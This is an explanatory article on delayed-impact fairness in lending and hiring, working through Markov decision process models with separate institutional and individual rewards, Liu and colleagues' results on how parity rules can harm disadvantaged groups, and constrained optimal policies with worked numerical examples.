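# Delayed-impact fairness in lending and hiring: Markov decision processes with separate rewards for the institution and the individual

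## Lending and hiring as repeated decisions with two reward functions

Delayed-impact fairness is a branch of research on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat social groups equally. It deals with how decisions affect people afterwards. Suppose a bank refuses a loan applicant, and she applies again a year later. In the meantime she has gone without the van she wanted for her business, may have fallen behind on a bill, and has no repaid loan to show the bank. The bank's second decision therefore depends partly on the effects of its first. The same is true when an employer reconsiders a candidate it rejected a year earlier.

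A decision's delayed impact is the change it causes in someone's later condition. To study it, researchers model lending and hiring as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of one party's successive decisions in which each decision changes the situation for the next. Accounting for fairness requires two reward functions, one for the institution, such as profit on loans, and one for each individual, such as getting a loan. The goal is to find the decision rule that earns the institution the most while groups of applicants fare equally well.

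### Fairness in a single round

Most fairness criteria began as tests of one decision, taken once. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. Equality of opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a replacement, requires the same approval rate only among qualified people, which in lending means those who would repay:

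Pr(approved | group A, would repay) = Pr(approved | group B, would repay)

It places no condition on the people who would default.

The two criteria can conflict. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The bank chooses between two rules for group B and treats group A the same way under either rule.

| | Would repay | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Approval rate | Approval rate among those who would repay |
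|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 48 | 2 | 50% | 80% |
| Group B, first rule | 40 | 24 | 26 | 50% | 60% |
| Group B, second rule | 40 | 32 | 3 | 35% | 80% |

The first rule satisfies demographic parity and fails equality of opportunity. The second does the reverse.

The first rule also illustrates one of Hardt and colleagues' objections to demographic parity. A bank can select applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy the criterion, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice, because a bank with little data on group B will select poorly there. They also object that demographic parity would forbid a bank with perfect foresight from approving exactly the 60 applicants in one group and the 40 in the other who will repay, because the approval rates would differ. Equality of opportunity allows this. It also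 becomes easier to satisfy as the bank's predictions improve, so more of the burden of poor prediction falls on the bank, which can improve its predictions, and less on the group it predicts badly.

Neither criterion accounts for what happens next year. Under the first rule, 26 members of group B default and will have that default on file if they apply again, while 16 who would have repaid are refused and have nothing on file. Under the second rule, those numbers are 3 and 8. The two rules therefore produce different groups of applicants for the next round, and a test of this round's approvals cannot detect the difference. Demographic parity counts the 26 defaults as approvals in group B's favour. Equality of opportunity avoids that mistake, but it treats whether a person would repay as fixed, although a refusal may make that person less likely to repay later.

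### The loan model

*Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) extends both criteria to MDPs, using a lending model small enough to work by hand. The paper was published in 2021 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. Its model is a convenient way to introduce the parts of an MDP one at a time.

The state is everything about the applicant that matters for the decision, which here means the bank's belief about the applicant's true probability of repaying, which it cannot see, and the applicant's group, which never changes. Wen and colleagues write this belief as a Beta distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, with two positive parameters, α and β, and mean α/(α+β). One can read α roughly as a count of repayments and β as a count of defaults, so Beta(6,4) is the belief of a bank that has seen about six repayments and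 four defaults and puts the chance of another repayment at 0.60.

An action is what the bank can do in a state: offer the loan or refuse it. Transitions are the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and the action. In the loan model they are:

- offer, and the applicant repays: (α, β) becomes (α + 1, β)
- offer, and the applicant defaults: (α, β) becomes (α, β + 1)
- refusal: (α, β) becomes (α, β + τ), with τ = 0.1

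For the applicant at Beta(6,4), a repaid loan gives Beta(7,4) and an estimate of 7/11, or 0.636. A default gives Beta(6,5) and an estimate of 0.545. If the bank refuses her, she moves to Beta(6,4.1) and an estimate of 0.594. Ten refusals in a row leave her at Beta(6,5), the same state as one default.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. An applicant who repays and then defaults reaches Beta(7,5), as does one who defaults and then repays. The bank needs no further history because the two parameters already summarize it.

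The third transition is odd because a refusal, unlike a repayment or a default, is not evidence about the applicant. After a repayment or default, the change in α or β is what a rational observer would conclude from it. Wen and colleagues include the 0.1 because they assume that being without credit damages the applicant's finances and makes her less able to repay later. The same pair of numbers therefore holds both what the bank has learned and what has happened to the applicant. Refusal also hurts people with short records more. At Beta(6,4) it lowers the estimated repayment probability by 0.006, whereas at Beta(60,40), with the same mean and ten times the record, it lowers it by 0.0006. This difference comes from the arithmetic of the Beta distribution, and nothing about going without a loan suggests that the harm should shrink in this way.

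Lending has no such drift. At Beta(6,4), weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.636 + 0.4 × 0.545 = 0.60, the estimate the bank started with, and the same holds in every state. In this model, a loan leaves the applicant's standing unchanged on average, while a refusal always lowers it. That is a strong assumption in favour of lending, and models in which defaults hurt borrowers more than repayments help them lead to quite different conclusions about over-lending.

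A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Offer whenever the mean is at least 0.85" is a policy, and so is one that offers a loan to applicants at Beta(6,4) three times in ten. To compare policies one has to add up rewards over many rounds, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much the later rounds count. Wen and colleagues define the cumulative reward as

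(1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the expected rewards in successive rounds and the factor in front only rescales the total. Take γ = 0.9 and give an applicant a reward of 1 for every loan offer. Someone who gets an offer every year collects 1. If the bank refuses her in the first year and accepts her ever after, she collects 0.9. An offer in the first year followed by permanent refusal is worth 0.1.

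The analysis so far assumes that refused applicants apply again. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption in a simulated lending market, where each person's probability of applying depends on earlier approvals and refusals, and a group that the bank keeps refusing gradually stops applying. The paper models this market with a family of MDPs, one for each policy the bank might adopt, which reduces to an ordinary MDP if application rates stay constant. Palit and colleagues argue that adding the application rate to the state of an ordinary MDP would not work, because the bank does not observe how likely people are to apply. A group that has stopped applying also generates no data, so two policies can produce identical bank records while sending that group's wealth along different paths.

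### What a loan is worth to the bank

In the loan model the bank's reward for an offer is its expected profit less a penalty for risk:

E[δI − (1 − δ)] − λ √Var[δI − (1 − δ)]

Here δ is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if she defaults, I is the interest rate, and the bank lends one unit of money. A refusal earns nothing. Wen and colleagues set I at about 0.173 and λ, the weight on risk, at 0.01. Without the risk term, a loan to someone who repays with probability p earns 0.173p − (1 − p) on average, which is zero at the break-even point, p = 1/1.173, or about 0.85. The risk term raises the break-even point slightly, to about 0.856.

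An offer to the applicant at Beta(6,4) is worth about −0.30 to the bank, and her estimated repayment probability would rise above break-even only after 18 repayments without a default. A bank that considers only the current loan refuses her and adds 0.1 to β. This lowers her estimate slightly, so the bank refuses her again next year.

In an MDP, the bank maximizes cumulative reward, so it will sometimes lend below the break-even point to find out who repays. For majority-group applicants with no loan history, Wen and colleagues use a distribution of repayment probability that is roughly Beta(0.65, 0.21), with a mean of 0.76. A first loan to such an applicant loses 0.11 on average. A single repayment raises the estimate to 0.89, and each later loan then earns about 0.04. About three in four applicants repay the first loan, and four further loans to each of them are enough, ignoring discounting,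 to recover the expected loss on the first.

If δ is a yes-or-no outcome, its variance depends only on the mean estimate, so the risk penalty for a single loan is the same at Beta(6,4) as at Beta(60,40). Wen and colleagues argue that a risk-averse bank may lend too little to minority applicants because it has less information about them. That is plausible about banks, but it does not follow from the single-loan formula. A short record does matter in the model, because each new result or refusal changes it more than it would a long one.

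Wen and colleagues use their model only to show what ignoring feedback can do, and it is no guide to the size of the effect in any actual credit market. The starting distributions come from data on FICO scores, the standard US credit scores, with White applicants as the majority group and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants together as the minority group, about 29% of the population. Every simulated applicant is then given a number of loans before the bank starts deciding, ten for the majority and seven for the minority, so that the minority starts with thinner records. Wen and colleagues chose those two numbers, the refusal penalty of 0.1 and the weight on risk by hand, "based on intuition", because estimating them would take data that follow the same people over time. They say they picked the interest rate so that the bank profits on the average applicant. That cannot be true of one loan,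 since the starting means, 0.76 and 0.50, are both below break-even. It could be true over a longer relationship in which the bank stops lending to those who default.

### Why one reward function is not enough

An ordinary MDP has a single reward function, which is enough for the bank's own planning but not for assessing fairness to applicants. Equalising the bank's reward across groups would mean earning the same profit from each, which applicants have no reason to care about. The bank could add applicants' interests to its reward, but somebody would then have to decide how much profit one loan offer is worth, and the total could still be high if one group got nearly all the offers.

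Wen and colleagues define separate rewards for the bank and the individual. The bank's reward is the risk-adjusted profit above. The individual's reward is 1 if the bank offers a loan and 0 if it refuses. The objective is to maximise the bank's reward, subject to the constraint that the cumulative averages of the individual rewards in the two groups differ by no more than a set tolerance. The two rewards conflict for the applicant at Beta(6,4), since an offer is worth −0.30 to the bank and 1 to her.

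The individual reward is deliberately crude. The individual receives 1 when she is offered the loan and keeps it even if she defaults. The constraint therefore concerns access to credit and directly extends demographic parity. The loan's consequences affect her reward only through the state, because a default lowers her estimate and so her chance of later offers.

The applicant's reward could instead measure how the loan affects her. In the lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), each person has a credit score from 1 to 10, which rises by one after a repayment, falls by one after a default and does not change after a refusal. Palit and colleagues track wealth, which grows when a borrower repays, because she has invested the money at a profit, and does not change after a default or a refusal. The table compares these options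 with the bank's profit, without the risk term, for an applicant who repays with probability 0.6.

| | Bank's profit | Offer counts as 1 | Change in the bank's estimate, from Beta(6,4) | Change in a ten-step credit score | Change in wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, repaid | +0.173 | 1 | +0.036 | +1 | gain |
| Loan, default | −1 | 1 | −0.055 | −1 | none |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | −0.006 | 0 | none |
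| Loan, on average | −0.296 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.6 of the gain |

The definitions give different averages in the last row, and the gaps are wider for weaker applicants. For someone who repays with probability 0.4, a loan still counts as 1 under the first definition and still raises expected wealth, but it lowers the expected credit score by 0.2. Whether that loan counts as a benefit or a harm depends on which column is the individual reward. A bank that equalises offers can therefore satisfy its constraint with loans that lower borrowers' scores.

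I would not call any one of these definitions the right one in general.

Offers are easy to observe and hard to manipulate, but they don't reflect debt. A credit score is a lender's measure of a person, so a rise in it benefits her mainly because lenders use it. Wealth comes closest to what people want from a loan, but a version in which default doesn't reduce the borrower's wealth leaves out the worst outcome for her.

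Valdrighi and colleagues adapt their MDP from Wen and colleagues and keep separate rewards for the institution and the individual because the two have different interests. The institution earns a(y − c), where a is 1 for an acceptance, y is 1 for a person who would repay, and c is the cost of accepting someone, set to 0.8 in the lending simulation. As an example of the individual's reward, they give a utility of 1 whenever the decision matches the outcome. Under that definition, an applicant benefits from being refused a loan on which she would have defaulted, whereas Wen and colleagues would record a 0. Valdrighi and colleagues also address a problem that the older model mostly sets aside, that a lender learns who would have repaid only among the people it accepted.

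### The same model for hiring

The loan model applies to hiring with few changes, illustrated here with invented numbers. The state is the employer's belief about the probability that a candidate does well in a year of work, again a Beta distribution. A good year adds 1 to α and a bad year adds 1 to β. If the employer turns the candidate down, β rises by 0.1 to reflect stale skills and a gap on the CV. The employer's reward is the value of the work less the pay, say 20,000 for a good year and −30,000 for a bad one, so hiring breaks even when the probability of a good year is 0.60. The individual's reward is 1 for a job offer.

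Two candidates, both at Beta(3,2), apply for one vacancy. Both have an estimate of 0.60, so the employer tosses a coin. The hired candidate has a good year, which raises the estimate to 0.667. The rejected candidate's estimate falls to 3/5.1, or 0.588, which is below the break-even point, although the employer has learned nothing new about her. If the employer instead breaks such ties by an old habit that favours one group, the two groups' estimates diverge even though they started out identical, and in the second year the employer can use the estimates to justify every choice.

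Counting an offer as 1 is more defensible in hiring than in lending, since an employee who does badly has still drawn a salary, while a borrower who defaults may be left with a debt. But hiring is harder to model because vacancies are limited, so an offer to one candidate can mean refusing another, and the basic loan model treats applicants one at a time. Wen and colleagues describe an extension in which the institution decides about a batch of people together, and the state then has to include the condition of everyone in the batch. With 100 possible states per candidate, a shortlist of ten has 100¹⁰ joint states, far too many to enumerate. A model with a single institution also cannot represent a rejected candidate finding work with another employer, or a refused borrower finding another bank.

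## Profit-maximising lending and the harm that parity rules can do

Because some loans lower borrowers' credit scores, a rule that raises a group's approval rate can leave the group worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, proved that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each lower a disadvantaged group's average score when a bank pursuing only profit would have raised it. This result is the strongest argument for letting lenders maximise profit without a parity rule, but it depends on how the bank's break-even point compares with the borrower's.

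### One round of lending

The model is an MDP with a single step. The bank decides, borrowers repay or default, and their scores change, so there are no later rewards to discount. Liu and colleagues chose one step because a system's designer usually knows when it will be evaluated and perhaps redesigned. They add that over longer periods, changes in the wider economy may outweigh the effect of the lending.

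Each person has a score x. The score distribution π_j(x) is the share of group j at each score, and g_j is group j's share of the population. Group A is the disadvantaged one. The bank's policy τ_j(x) is the probability that it lends to a member of group j with score x. A borrower with score x repays with probability ρ(x), whichever group she belongs to, because the model assumes that the score contains everything relevant to repayment. The values of a loan to the two parties are then

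- to the bank: u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))
- to the borrower: Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Here u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋ the loss on a default, written as a negative number. Likewise c₊ is the number of points that repayment adds to the score, and c₋ is the (negative) change after a default. Summing over everyone gives the bank's total utility and each group's average score change:

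U = Σ_j g_j Σ_x π_j(x) τ_j(x) u(x)

Δμ_j = Σ_x π_j(x) τ_j(x) Δ(x)

Refused applicants add zero to both sums but still count as members of the group, so a large gain for a few borrowers becomes a small average gain if the bank refuses everyone else.

The selection rate, β, is the share of a group that gets loans. Both u and Δ rise with the score, so for any selection rate the bank earns most, and the group gains most, if the bank lends to the highest scorers first. Liu and colleagues prove that the bank can therefore consider only threshold policies. It then has to choose only how far down each group's list of scores to lend.

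### Two break-even points

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, while repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and default removes 150. Then

u = ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4, which is zero at ρ = 0.80

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150, which is zero at ρ = 2/3

The bank lends to applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.80, and borrowers gain on average when that probability is above two thirds. An applicant with a probability of 0.75 would gain about 19 points on average from a loan, but the bank would lose 0.25 on average, so it turns her down. For both the bank and the borrower, the break-even probability is the loss from default divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from repayment, so it depends only on the ratio of loss to gain.

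Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is the stricter party, meaning that Δ(x) is positive wherever u(x) is positive. With these formulas, the ratio of the loss from default to the gain from repayment must be higher for the bank than for the borrower. Here the ratios are 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. The reasoning is that a bank loses the money it lent when a borrower defaults and earns only interest when she repays.

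Given the assumption, a profit-maximising bank cannot lower any group's average score. It lends only where u is positive, so every loan is expected to raise the borrower's score, and the scores of people who get no loan don't change. This holds whatever the group's size or scores. The bank also applies one threshold to everybody, whereas parity rules generally require a different threshold for each group, which Liu and colleagues note may face legal challenges.

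The guarantee covers only averages. Of 100 borrowers who each repay with probability 0.80, about 20 will default and lose 150 points each, although the average change is +30. The guarantee also does not limit the gap between groups. If the bank lends to most of group B and few of group A, both averages rise, but B's rises much more.

### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues' outcome curve plots a group's average score change against its selection rate. Its slope at any point is the expected score change of the next person to get a loan. The curve rises while that person's repayment probability is above two thirds, peaks when it equals two thirds, and falls afterwards. Each additional borrower has a lower score than the one before, so the slope never increases and the curve has a single hump.

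The table works this out for an invented group A with five equal tiers, using the loan values above.

| Share of group A | Repayment probability | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected score change per loan | Group's average change if the bank lends down to this tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 20% | 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −1.0 | −15 | +9.0 |
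| 20% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −60 | −3.0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | −3.0 | −105 | −24.0 |

A profit-maximising bank lends to 20% of the group, and the group gains 10.5 points on average. The average gain peaks when the bank lends to 40%, falls back to 10.5 points at 50%, and reaches zero at 75%.

Active harm is a fall in the group's average score, which here occurs at any selection rate above 75%. Relative harm is a smaller average gain than profit maximisation would have produced, and it occurs at rates above 50% or below 20%. A parity rule therefore improves on profit maximisation only if it puts group A's rate between 20% and 50%. Parity rules don't ensure this, because they set group A's rate by reference to group B.

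### Demographic parity and small groups

Suppose 80% of group B's members have a repayment probability of 0.9 and the other 20% have a repayment probability of 0.4. Without a parity rule, the bank lends to 80% of group B and 20% of group A. Demographic parity forces the bank to lend to the same share of each group, and it will choose the most profitable share.

Raising the common rate above 20% brings in more borrowers from both groups. Each extra borrower from B earns the bank 0.5, while each extra borrower from A loses it 0.5, then 1, then 2 as it moves down the tiers. Whether the increase is profitable depends on how many people are in each group.

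| Group A's share of the population | Common selection rate | Group A's average score change | Compared with profit maximisation (+10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 80% | −3.0 | Active harm |
| 20% to 33% | 60% | +9.0 | Relative harm |
| 33% to 50% | 40% | +12.0 | Improvement |
| Above 50% | 20% | +10.5 | No change for A, and B's rate drops from 80% to 20% |

When group A is small, the bank would rather make a few bad loans to A than give up many good loans to B, so it raises A's rate to match B's. Some of the additional loans go to people who will probably default. When group A is large, the bad loans would cost too much, so the bank lowers B's rate instead.

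The general theorem has the same structure. Take any selection rate between the two groups' profit-maximising rates. Liu and colleagues prove that if group A's share of the population is below a cut-off, demographic parity pushes A's rate above the chosen one. The cut-off is

g₀ = 1 / (1 − u_A/u_B)

where u_A and u_B are the bank's expected profits on the next borrower in each group. In the fourth tier, u_A is −2 and u_B is 0.5, which gives 0.20, the boundary in the first row. Active harm also requires that group B's profit-maximising rate lies beyond group A's harm threshold, as 80% lies beyond 75% here. The groups that parity rules are supposed to help are often small and often have lower scores, so the conditions are not exotic.

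A looser rule can be better for group A. If group A is 18% of the population and the rule allows the two approval rates to differ by 40 percentage points, the bank's cheapest option is to leave B at 80% and raise A to 40%, the peak of the curve. Liu and colleagues show that if a bank pays a penalty for unequal rates instead of facing a strict ban, its policy moves steadily from profit maximisation towards full parity as the penalty grows. In this example, an intermediate policy is better for group A than either profit maximisation or full parity.

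### Equality of opportunity can lend too much or too little

Under equality of opportunity, in the same example with group A at 18% of the population, the bank lends to 60% of A, including 79% of A's would-be repayers. It cuts its lending rate for B to about 70% so that the same share of B's would-be repayers get loans. Group A gains 9.0 points, which is less than under profit maximisation but avoids the loss that demographic parity causes.

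Liu and colleagues show that this ordering holds if the two groups' score distributions have the same shape with A's shifted down, repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above A's average would still raise A's scores. Under these conditions, demographic parity causes active harm at some population shares where equality of opportunity does not, and the reverse never happens. Outside them there is no general ranking, and equality of opportunity can also cause active harm. With group A at 10% of the population in the example, the bank lends to 76% of A and A's average score falls by 0.6.

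Equality of opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would have chosen to. This happens when group A has a large gap between strong and weak applicants. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues to use the loan values above, 80% of group A repay with probability 0.9 and the other 20% with probability 0.1. In group B, 90% repay with probability 0.9 and 10% with probability 0.7. Group B is more likely to repay overall, and a profit-maximising bank lends to 80% of A and 90% of B.

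Almost nobody in A's weaker tier would repay, however, so the bank already reaches 97% of A's would-be repayers. In group B it misses the many repayers in the 0.7 tier and reaches only 92%. A is therefore the favoured group under equality of opportunity. The bank can restore equality by lending to B's weaker tier at a loss or by turning away good borrowers in A. Turning them away is cheaper if A makes up less than about 60% of the population. The bank then lends to 76% of A, and the group's average gain drops from 42.0 points to 39.7. Demographic parity cannot reduce lending to the group with the lower profit-maximising rate in this way.

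Liu and colleagues state the result without any condition on group size. That is right when scores are fine-grained, because the bank then gives up almost no profit by dropping the last borrower it accepts in A. With only two score tiers, the bank gives up profit on every borrower it drops, so group size matters.

### The FICO experiment

To see where real groups would fall on the curve, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, a type of FICO score that runs from 300 to 850. The data, which the US Federal Reserve published and Hardt and colleagues prepared, record race and subsequent defaults. Liu and colleagues compared Black and non-Hispanic white people, with population shares of 18% and 82%. A person counted as defaulting if they left at least one account unpaid for 90 days or more in the following 18 to 24 months.

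"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" (Liu et al., 2018) lets the repayment probability at each score differ between the groups, because it did in the data. This relaxes the paper's own assumption that repayment probability depends only on the score. The paper sets the score changes at +75 for repayment and −150 for default, and tests two ratios of the bank's loss on a default to its profit on a repayment.

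| Bank's loss on default, relative to profit on repayment | Bank lends above | Result for the Black group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.80 | Demographic parity lowers the average score. Profit maximisation and equality of opportunity both raise it, by similar amounts |
| 10 to 1 | 0.91 | None of the three policies lowers the average score |

When a default loses the bank ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank is so cautious with everyone that matching the white group's rate no longer takes it past the Black group's harm threshold. Liu and colleagues remark that fairness criteria may do better in such a setting, where the bank's interests are further from the borrowers'. A parity rule is therefore most useful when the bank is already too strict, and does harm when the bank's own threshold is closer to the borrowers' break-even point.

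The experiment shows that actual American score distributions are unequal enough for the theorem to apply, but not that demographic parity has lowered anyone's score. The score distributions and default rates are real, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points are modelling choices and the loans were simulated. The default measure is also indirect, since someone who falls behind on an old credit card might still have repaid a new loan. Readers can try other values with the code that Liu published as *delayedimpact*.

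### When default is cheap for the lender

The case for profit maximisation depends on the bank requiring a higher repayment probability than borrowers need to gain on average. If a default costs the bank only 1, the same as it earns from a repayment, then u = 2ρ − 1 and the bank lends when ρ is above 0.50. Borrowers still gain on average only when ρ is above two thirds. At a repayment probability of 0.6, the bank makes an average of 0.2 per loan and the borrower loses an average of 15 points. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call such borrowers "extractive candidates" and prove that none exist under the assumption of Liu and colleagues.

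In the five-tier group the bank would now lend to 60%, and the average would still rise by 9.0, because the strong borrowers gain more in total than the weak borrowers lose. In a group with 20% at 0.9 and 80% at 0.6, it would lend to everyone and lower the average by 1.5, so profit maximisation alone would cause active harm.

A ratio of 1 to 1 is plausible. A lender has this ratio if it charges 20% interest and recovers four fifths of a defaulted loan from collateral, or if it charges 100% and recovers nothing. The ratio is higher for an unsecured loan at ordinary interest. In the model of Wen and colleagues, the bank's ratio is nearly 6 to 1.

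The assumption can also fail if a default lowers the borrower's credit score by a larger amount. If the drop were 450 points instead of 150, borrowers would need a repayment probability of about 0.86 to gain on average, and a bank that lent to anyone above 0.80 would, on average, harm borrowers between 0.80 and 0.86. With the bank's ratio at 4 to 1, the assumption fails once a default lowers the score by more than 300 points. It could well hold for mortgages and fail for short-term credit, so it has to be checked with data for each kind of loan.

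Profit-maximising is even less reliable as protection for individuals in hiring. The employer in the earlier hiring example breaks even on candidates with a 0.60 chance of a good year. Suppose a bad year sets an employee's prospects back twice as far as a good year advances them. Candidates whose chance of a good year is between 0.60 and two thirds would then damage their prospects on average by taking the job, although they would draw a salary. The employer would still profit from hiring them.

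### Underestimated scores

The results so far assume that the bank knows everyone's repayment probability. Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that systematically underestimates group A's scores, and they prove that it lends less to A than it would with accurate scores, under both profit maximisation and demographic parity. The same holds under equality of opportunity if the bank also underestimates the share of A's would-be repayers that it lends to.

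Suppose the bank mistakes half of the five-tier group's best borrowers for members of the 0.7 tier. It then lends to 10% of the group instead of 20%, and the average gain falls from 10.5 points to 5.25. A parity rule now improves on profit maximisation if it sets A's lending rate anywhere between 10% and 66%, compared with 20% to 50% when scores are accurate. If A is a quarter of the population, demographic parity still produces a common rate of 60% and an average gain of 9.0 points. This is a relative harm when scores are accurate, because profit maximisation would yield 10.5 points, but it is well above the 5.25 points that profit maximisation yields when scores are underestimated.

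This happens because the benchmark got worse. The harm threshold stays at 75%, since it depends on how people actually repay. But underestimation can also make loans to A look more expensive to the bank, so it chooses a lower common rate and is less likely to exceed the threshold. Both effects favour parity rules, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the possibility of measurement error should be considered in arguments for them. Such error is a real possibility because a bank that has refused most of a group has few repayments that could reveal its mistake.

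### If refusal does harm

In the model, refusal does no harm. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption for credit scores, arguing that a declined application lowers a score only slightly compared with a default. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) redrew the lending model as a causal graph in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, and they object that going without a loan could cause further financial trouble. Wen and colleagues' refusal penalty accounts for this harm.

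Liu and colleagues show how to add it. Give refusal its own expected effect, Δ_n(x), alongside the effect of a loan, Δ_p(x), and the group's average change becomes

Δμ_j = Σ_x π_j(x) [τ_j(x) Δ_p(x) + (1 − τ_j(x)) Δ_n(x)]

They state that all their results hold if the benefit of a loan over a refusal still rises with the score and profit maximisation still does not lower the group's average. The second condition was previously a theorem but now has to be assumed. The table shows how easily it fails in the five-tier group when every refusal lowers the score by the same number of points.

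| Points lost per refusal | Profit maximisation (lends to 20%) | Demographic parity, A a quarter of the population (60%) | Demographic parity, A 18% of the population (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.5 | +9.0 | −3.0 |
| 10 | +2.5 | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| 15 | −1.5 | +3.0 | −6.0 |
| 30 | −13.5 | −3.0 | −9.0 |

Once refused applicants lose more than about 13 points each, profit maximisation causes active harm, although every loan still helps the borrower on average. A penalty far smaller than the 150 points for a default is enough, because four fifths of the group are refused. Above 22.5 points, even the parity rule that over-lends leaves the group better off than profit maximisation does. The case against parity rules is therefore strongest for groups whose members lose little by going without credit.

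### Beyond one round

Later simulations have given conflicting results on whether this effect lasts. *FairSense* (2025) simulated lending over time and found, in a sensitivity analysis, that a profit-maximising lender reduces long-term unfairness more than one bound by equality of opportunity. The bank's utility also affected the outcome, as expected from the comparison of ratios.

Palit and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their simulated lending market. The wealth gap between men and women was large under both policies, about 1,087 units under equality of opportunity and about 1,181 under profit maximisation, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. The men started out wealthier and applied more often, so equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants still sent most of the loans to men. The lender met its fairness constraint early on and then behaved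 much like a profit-maximiser.

This result is compatible with the 2018 theorem because the two concern different harms. The theorem concerns a fall in one group's average. Harm in that simulator is the gap between groups, and default does not reduce wealth, so it cannot represent over-lending. The result does show that we cannot conclude from the theorem that a lender left to itself will look after the disadvantaged group in the long run. Liu and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and propose instead that the bank maximise the disadvantaged group's outcome directly, within a limit on lost profit.

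A bank that looks further ahead can also benefit from making a loan at a small loss today, because the loan can raise the borrower's score enough to make her profitable when she applies again. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses score dynamics adapted from Liu and colleagues to show that, after a single round of such changes, a fairer policy can leave both the bank and the disadvantaged group better off than the profit-maximising one.

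## Optimal policies when groups must receive equal cumulative rewards

A bank that plans ahead will sometimes lend at a loss, but only to people who are likely enough to make up for it with later business. One group may contain far fewer such people than another. Wen and colleagues still have the bank maximize profit, but only among policies that give both groups the same average individual reward over time.

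### The constraint

Write R(s,a) for what action a in state s is worth to the bank, and w(s,a) for what it is worth to the applicant. Under a policy π, someone who starts in group A can expect the cumulative individual reward

w_A(π) = (1 − γ) × E[w(s₀,a₀) + γw(s₁,a₁) + γ²w(s₂,a₂) + … | starts in group A]

and w_B(π) is the same quantity for group B. The policy satisfies demographic parity with tolerance ε if

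|w_A(π) − w_B(π)| ≤ ε

Exact parity is the case ε = 0.

When w is 1 for an offer and 0 for a refusal, w_A(π) is the share of periods in which a member of A gets an offer, with later periods counting less. At γ = 0.9, the first period has 10% of the weight and the first seven have just over half. If nobody's circumstances changed, the constraint would reduce to demographic parity.

The definition uses one discount factor for both the institution and the individual. If a bank gives little weight to its rewards next year, its applicants' rewards next year get equally little weight. This is hard to justify morally, but the solution method below depends on it.

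The equality-of-opportunity version uses the same formula but averages only over people who are qualified at the start. In the loan model, Wen and colleagues call an applicant qualified if her true probability of repaying is above some cut-off. The bank cannot see that probability, but if refusals did no harm, it could weight each offer by the chance that the applicant is qualified, given her record. For the applicant at Beta(6,4) and a cut-off of 0.85, that chance is about 3.4%, so an offer to her would barely count. With the refusal penalty, the true probability changes over time, so the bank would also have to keep track of who was qualified at the start.

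Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021) use a closely related constraint in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*. They model each group as its own MDP and require approximately equal discounted rewards across groups. They also prove that the gap between two groups breaks down into differences between their reward functions, between the policies applied to them, and between the states their members pass through. So a bank can treat two groups identically and still leave a gap if one group spends more time in bad states.

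### An example with two scores

In an invented example, groups A and B are equal in size and the discount factor is 1/2. Everyone in A starts with a high credit score, and everyone in B starts with a low one. A loan to a high-score borrower earns the bank 1 and leaves the score high. A loan to a low-score borrower loses the bank 0.8 on average and raises the score to high with probability 1/2. A refusal changes neither the score nor the bank's earnings. Individuals receive a reward of 1 each time they are offered a loan.

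Without a constraint, the bank lends to A and refuses B. It earns 1 per period from half the population and nothing from the other half, for an average of 0.50.

Exact parity requires as many offers for B as for A, and the most profitable way to achieve this is to lend to everyone. Half of B's remaining low scorers move up in each period, so the share of B with a low score is 1, then 1/2, then 1/4. The discount weights on those periods are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the weighted share of time B spends at a low score is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The bank earns 2/3 × (−0.8) + 1/3 × 1 = −0.20 per period from each member of B, and its average falls to 0.40.

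If the groups' cumulative rewards may differ by some tolerance, the bank saves money by lending to B's low scorers only some of the time. If it lends to them with probability p in each period, B's cumulative reward is 3p/(2 + p).

| Constraint | Chance of a loan for a low scorer in B | B's cumulative reward (A's is 1) | Bank's average reward per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tolerance 0.5 | 2/5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
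| Tolerance 0.1 | 6/7 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Exact parity | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

A chance of 6/7, or about 0.86, is enough to produce a cumulative reward of 0.9 because those who move up get a loan every time afterwards. Exact parity reduces the bank's best attainable reward by a fifth, and a tolerance of 0.1 hardly reduces that loss.

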